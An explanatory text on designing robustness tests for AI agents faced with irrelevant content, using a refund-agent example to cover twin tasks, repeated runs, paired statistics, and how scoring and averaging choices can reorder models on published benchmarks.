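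Some testers search for distractors that make a model fail, but a model can also fail by chance. If they try 20 distractors on an unreliable agent and keep the one that preceded a failure, that distractor may be harmless. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which tested automatically altered maths problems, checked for this in two ways. It compared the altered problems with the same number of repeated attempts at the originals, then ran the problems that had caused failures five more times. The altered problems caused more failures than repeated attempts at the originals, and those that were rerun continued to cause failures.

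### Vary one feature at a time

Testers should vary the topic, amount, position and source of irrelevant content separately, or they won't know which one harmed the agent's performance. To test the amount, they should replace neutral text with distractors while keeping the total length the same.

Small amounts are especially informative. When Gao and colleagues did this with 128,000 tokens, replacing the first tenth of the filler often did a large part of the total damage, and 58% of it in one case. Their explanation is that passages compete for a fixed total of attention. In one model, they estimated that a token of on-topic text had about 340 times the weight of a token of simple filler. If a tenth of the added text is on-topic, its share of the weight is

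(0.1 × 340) ÷ (0.1 × 340 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 97%

Further distractors can therefore lower performance only a little. A test that compared only 50 surplus orders with 100 might find no difference and wrongly suggest that the number of orders doesn't matter. Comparing none, one, two and ten would be better.

For an agent, position means both where the distractor appears in an output and at which step that output arrives. Source means whether the customer or a tool supplied the text, and the text should be identical in both cases.

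Testing every combination takes many runs. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) crosses four lengths, ten positions, four levels of distractor similarity and four kinds of reasoning, which makes 640 combinations with only five examples of each. For the refund agent, two topics, three amounts, three positions and two sources would make 36 versions of every task. With 200 tasks and five runs of each version, the test would take 36,000 runs.

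A smaller design starts from one standard version and changes one feature at a time, which takes seven versions and 7,000 runs. It would miss harm that occurs only when features are combined, such as a distractor that misleads the agent only when it is both on-topic and at the top of the record. The tester could add a few combinations that seem likely to matter.

Tests with surplus tools already vary some of these features separately. *ToolMATH* (2026) varies how similar the extra tools are and how many there are. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) varies their number and kind, and found that accuracy stayed about the same even when every extra tool had the same name as the right one. Experiments that vary the text tools return in similar ways would be more useful here.

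### Add twins that need the same content

An agent that always refunds the first order can pass the original test but will fail its twin, a second test with the same record in which the agent needs the toaster order instead.

The twin's answer has to depend on the content. A request to refund the cheapest delivered order would be a poor twin. The agent needs the toaster's price to compare the orders, but the kettle is the cheapest, so an agent that ignored the toaster would still refund the right order. If the request were to refund the most expensive delivered order, the same agent would refund $38 instead of the toaster's $52.

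Twins are especially important for testing a remedy. Suppose a filter lowers the share of runs with an intrusion error from 12% to 3%, but raises the share of twins in which the agent ignores needed content from 4% to 15%. A test without twins would show only the improvement. Whether the shop should use the filter depends on how often customers make each kind of request.

### Run each version several times

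*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary from run to run. The researchers tested six combinations of model and settings with each of two harnesses, and ran each setup ten times on the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They report that most papers on agents run each task only once, so a published gain of two or three points could easily be luck.

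Small differences in an agent's wording early in a run can change whether it succeeds. In one pair of runs, an agent produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded. A distractor will also change an agent's wording, so it could change the outcome of a task without misleading the agent.

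Average scores can hide this instability. In *AgentLens* (2026), the overall scores from five identical runs of a coding agent had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of a task and 0.10 on another.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs. If an agent solves a task in a share p of runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Two agents could both solve 80% of 200 tasks on average but differ in consistency. If one always solves the same 160 tasks, its consistency is 1. If the other has an 80% chance of solving each task, its consistency is 0.36. Between two clean runs, none of the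 first agent's results would change, while about 64 of the second agent's would.

Evaluators can reduce noise by averaging several runs at the model's normal temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Bjarnason and colleagues found just as much variation at temperature zero, and one agent's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because the test then measures a different behaviour.

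Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with 500 tasks and typical variation, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes two runs of each, a 2-point difference takes nine and a 1-point difference takes 36. With 200 tasks of the same kind, the tester would need about 2.5 times as many runs.

More runs don't make up for having too few tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise caused by varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Repeating runs reduces only the first kind, but Wang found that the first kind was usually larger when comparing two models on the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, with one run per model and no pairing, two models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results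 question by question and averaging many runs reduced this to 2 to 4 points.

Ten versions of one task should not be counted as ten independent tasks. Miller describes a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, while allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34, three times as much. The same correction applies to tests such as GSM-IC, whose thousands of altered problems come from 100 originals.

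### What to measure

Suppose a tester runs 200 refund tasks once in each version. The agent completes 160 of the clean tasks and 140 of those with distractors. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in success | clean success rate − success rate with distractors | 80% − 70% = 10 points |
| Relative fall | fall in success ÷ clean success rate | 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5% |
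| Intrusion rate | runs with a wrong outcome that visibly uses the distractor ÷ all runs with distractors | 24 ÷ 200 = 12% |
| Over-filtering rate | twin runs with a wrong outcome that leaves out the needed content ÷ all twin runs | 16 ÷ 200 = 8% |
| Extra tokens per success | (tokens ÷ successes with distractors) − (tokens ÷ successes when clean) | 35,000 − 25,000 = 10,000 |

The intrusion rate can miss some of the harm, because a distracted agent may make a mistake that doesn't use the distractor. It can also include tasks the agent would have failed anyway, which is how there can be 24 intrusion errors here when successes fell by only 20.

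The token count in each formula includes failed runs because the shop pays for them too. In Xu and colleagues' study, one model's successes per million tokens fell by 44% on the altered tasks. But some of the extra tokens may be the added text itself, which the model processes again at every step. In the example, the 200 clean runs used 4.0 million tokens and the runs with distractors used 4.9 million. If each distractor was 300 tokens long and stayed in the context for ten steps, the distractors account for 600,000 of the 900,000 extra tokens. Running the neutral version would show how much of the increase comes from the added length. Another option is to count extra tool calls per success, again including failed runs, because longer text doesn't automatically lead to more calls.

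Scoring must not penalize a change in wording. On one dataset, Gao and colleagues found that requiring an exact text match marked 36 of 200 answers wrong although they were right, for example because a model wrote "three" instead of "3". If a distractor made such rewordings more common, it would seem to lower accuracy even if the answers were still right. For actions such as refunds, checking the final state of the database avoids this problem.

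The tester also needs to record whether the agent saw the distractor. An agent that requests only order 4417 never reads about the toaster, which is sensible but doesn't show that the agent could have ignored the toaster. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *When Tools Fail*, which tests how agents recover from broken tools. In their test, ToolMaze, they calculate the recovery rate only from runs in which the agent met the fault. When several tools could do the same job, they put the fault in whichever one the agent chose first. A tester could place distractors the same way, so that the agent sees one in nearly every run.

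### The worked example

The fall of 10 points conceals changes in both directions. Compared with the clean run, 30 tasks went from success to failure and 10 from failure to success. With n tasks, b losses and c gains, the standard error of the fall is approximately

√{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] ÷ n} = √[(0.20 − 0.01) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.031

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true fall is probably between 4 and 16 points. If the tester had ignored the pairing and compared only the two totals, the interval would have been about 2 to 18.

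Another way to analyze the result is to look only at the 40 tasks whose outcomes changed. If distractors made no difference, losses and gains would be equally likely. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) bases an exact test on this. Here the test gives the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 30 times in 40 tosses, which is about 1 in 900, so the fall is unlikely to be due to luck.

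That doesn't mean distractors caused all 30 losses. To find out how many tasks change by chance, the tester should repeat the clean run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, between two samples from the same model, as a check where the true difference is known to be zero. The results for the refund agent might look like this:

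| Compared with the first clean run | Losses | Gains | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second clean run | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Neutral text | 18 | 12 | −6 |
| Distractor | 30 | 10 | −20 |

Twelve tasks went from success to failure when nothing had changed, so a similar number of the 30 losses could be due to chance. To find out which tasks the distractor affects, the tester would have to run each one many times with and without the distractor.

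The neutral text accounts for 3 of the 10 points, which leaves 7 for the distractor's content. But the same formula gives an interval of about −2 to 8 around those 3 points. One run of each version is enough to show that the distractors did harm, but not to show how much of the harm came from the extra length.

The second clean run also shows how much repeating the runs would help. The variance in the formula is 0.19, of which chance changes between identical runs account for 24 ÷ 200 = 0.12. The remaining 0.07 arises because the distractor does more harm on some tasks than on others. Averaging five runs of each version would divide only the chance part by five, reducing the variance to 0.07 + 0.12/5 = 0.094. The interval would then be about 6 to 14 points, assuming that chance has the same effect with and without the distractor. Beyond five runs, adding more runs would narrow the interval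 much less than adding more tasks.

### How the score can reorder models

The same results can make either of two models look more robust. Xu and colleagues' results on Toolathlon, a set of long software tasks, include this pair:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0% | 23.0% | 9.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0% | 7.1% | 4.9 | 40.8% |

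Kimi-K3 lost the most points of the ten models. Qwen3.8-Max had the third-smallest loss in points but the third-largest relative loss. A shop that wants to know how many more refunds will fail needs the loss in points, while the relative loss shows what share of its successes an agent loses.

The relative fall is very sensitive to luck when the original score is low. Qwen3.8-Max scored 12% by solving three of the 25 original tasks. Its relative fall would have been 11% if it had solved two, and 56% if it had solved four. Repeating the original tasks would improve this comparison while adding relatively few runs, because each one serves as the baseline for 12 altered versions.

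Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by original accuracy, capped at 1. The cap can make an unaffected agent look slightly fragile. Suppose an agent scores 80% without distractors, and distractors have no effect on it, but by chance it scores 82% in one test with them and 78% in another. The capped ratios are 1 and 0.975, which average less than 1. Without the cap, the average would be 1.

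The method of averaging can reorder models too. With random documents in the context, these are the relative falls of two models in Lee and colleagues' NoisyBench:

| Average over 11 datasets | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, as published | 25% | 23% |
| Ordinary mean | 15% | 22% |

DeepSeek-R1 is slightly more fragile by the harmonic mean but clearly more robust by the ordinary mean. Most of the difference comes from the shop and airline tasks, where its scores fell to 36 and 26. Reporting each dataset separately would let readers see this.

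### How existing benchmarks compare

This table compares four agent benchmarks with the design above:

| Benchmark | Irrelevant content | Check on the altered tasks | Feature worth keeping | Main gap for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoisyBench | Random documents, random chats or on-topic text | A filter removed 2.7% of the data | Compares random text with on-topic text | The added text comes before the question, not from a tool |
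| AgentNoiseBench | Surplus information in user messages and tool outputs | Each task must stay solvable | Averages several runs | The headline score also includes false and missing information |
| AgentPerturb | Surplus text in requests, procedures, earlier conversation or tool lists | A second model checks every change | Pairs each original task with its altered versions and counts tokens | One run of each version, with 25 tasks per benchmark |
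| ToolMaze | None, because it tests failed and false replies | Researchers list the valid solutions in advance | Counts recovery only when the agent met the fault | Recovering from a fault is a different skill from ignoring surplus text |

In AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues also count a run as a success only if the result is correct and every step is valid, which excludes answers that are correct by luck. This could be too strict for irrelevant content. An agent that briefly looked up the toaster, realized its mistake and refunded the kettle would fail, although the customer got the right refund. Reporting the mistaken lookup as extra tool calls would be more informative.

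None of the four benchmarks includes twins in its main comparisons. They wouldn't be hard to add to a simulated shop such as τ-bench, where customers' accounts can already contain orders that a task doesn't need. A tester could delete those orders for the clean version, replace them with unrelated text for the neutral version, and, for the twin, keep the orders and write a second request that needs them. The database would show whether the agent had handled each version correctly.
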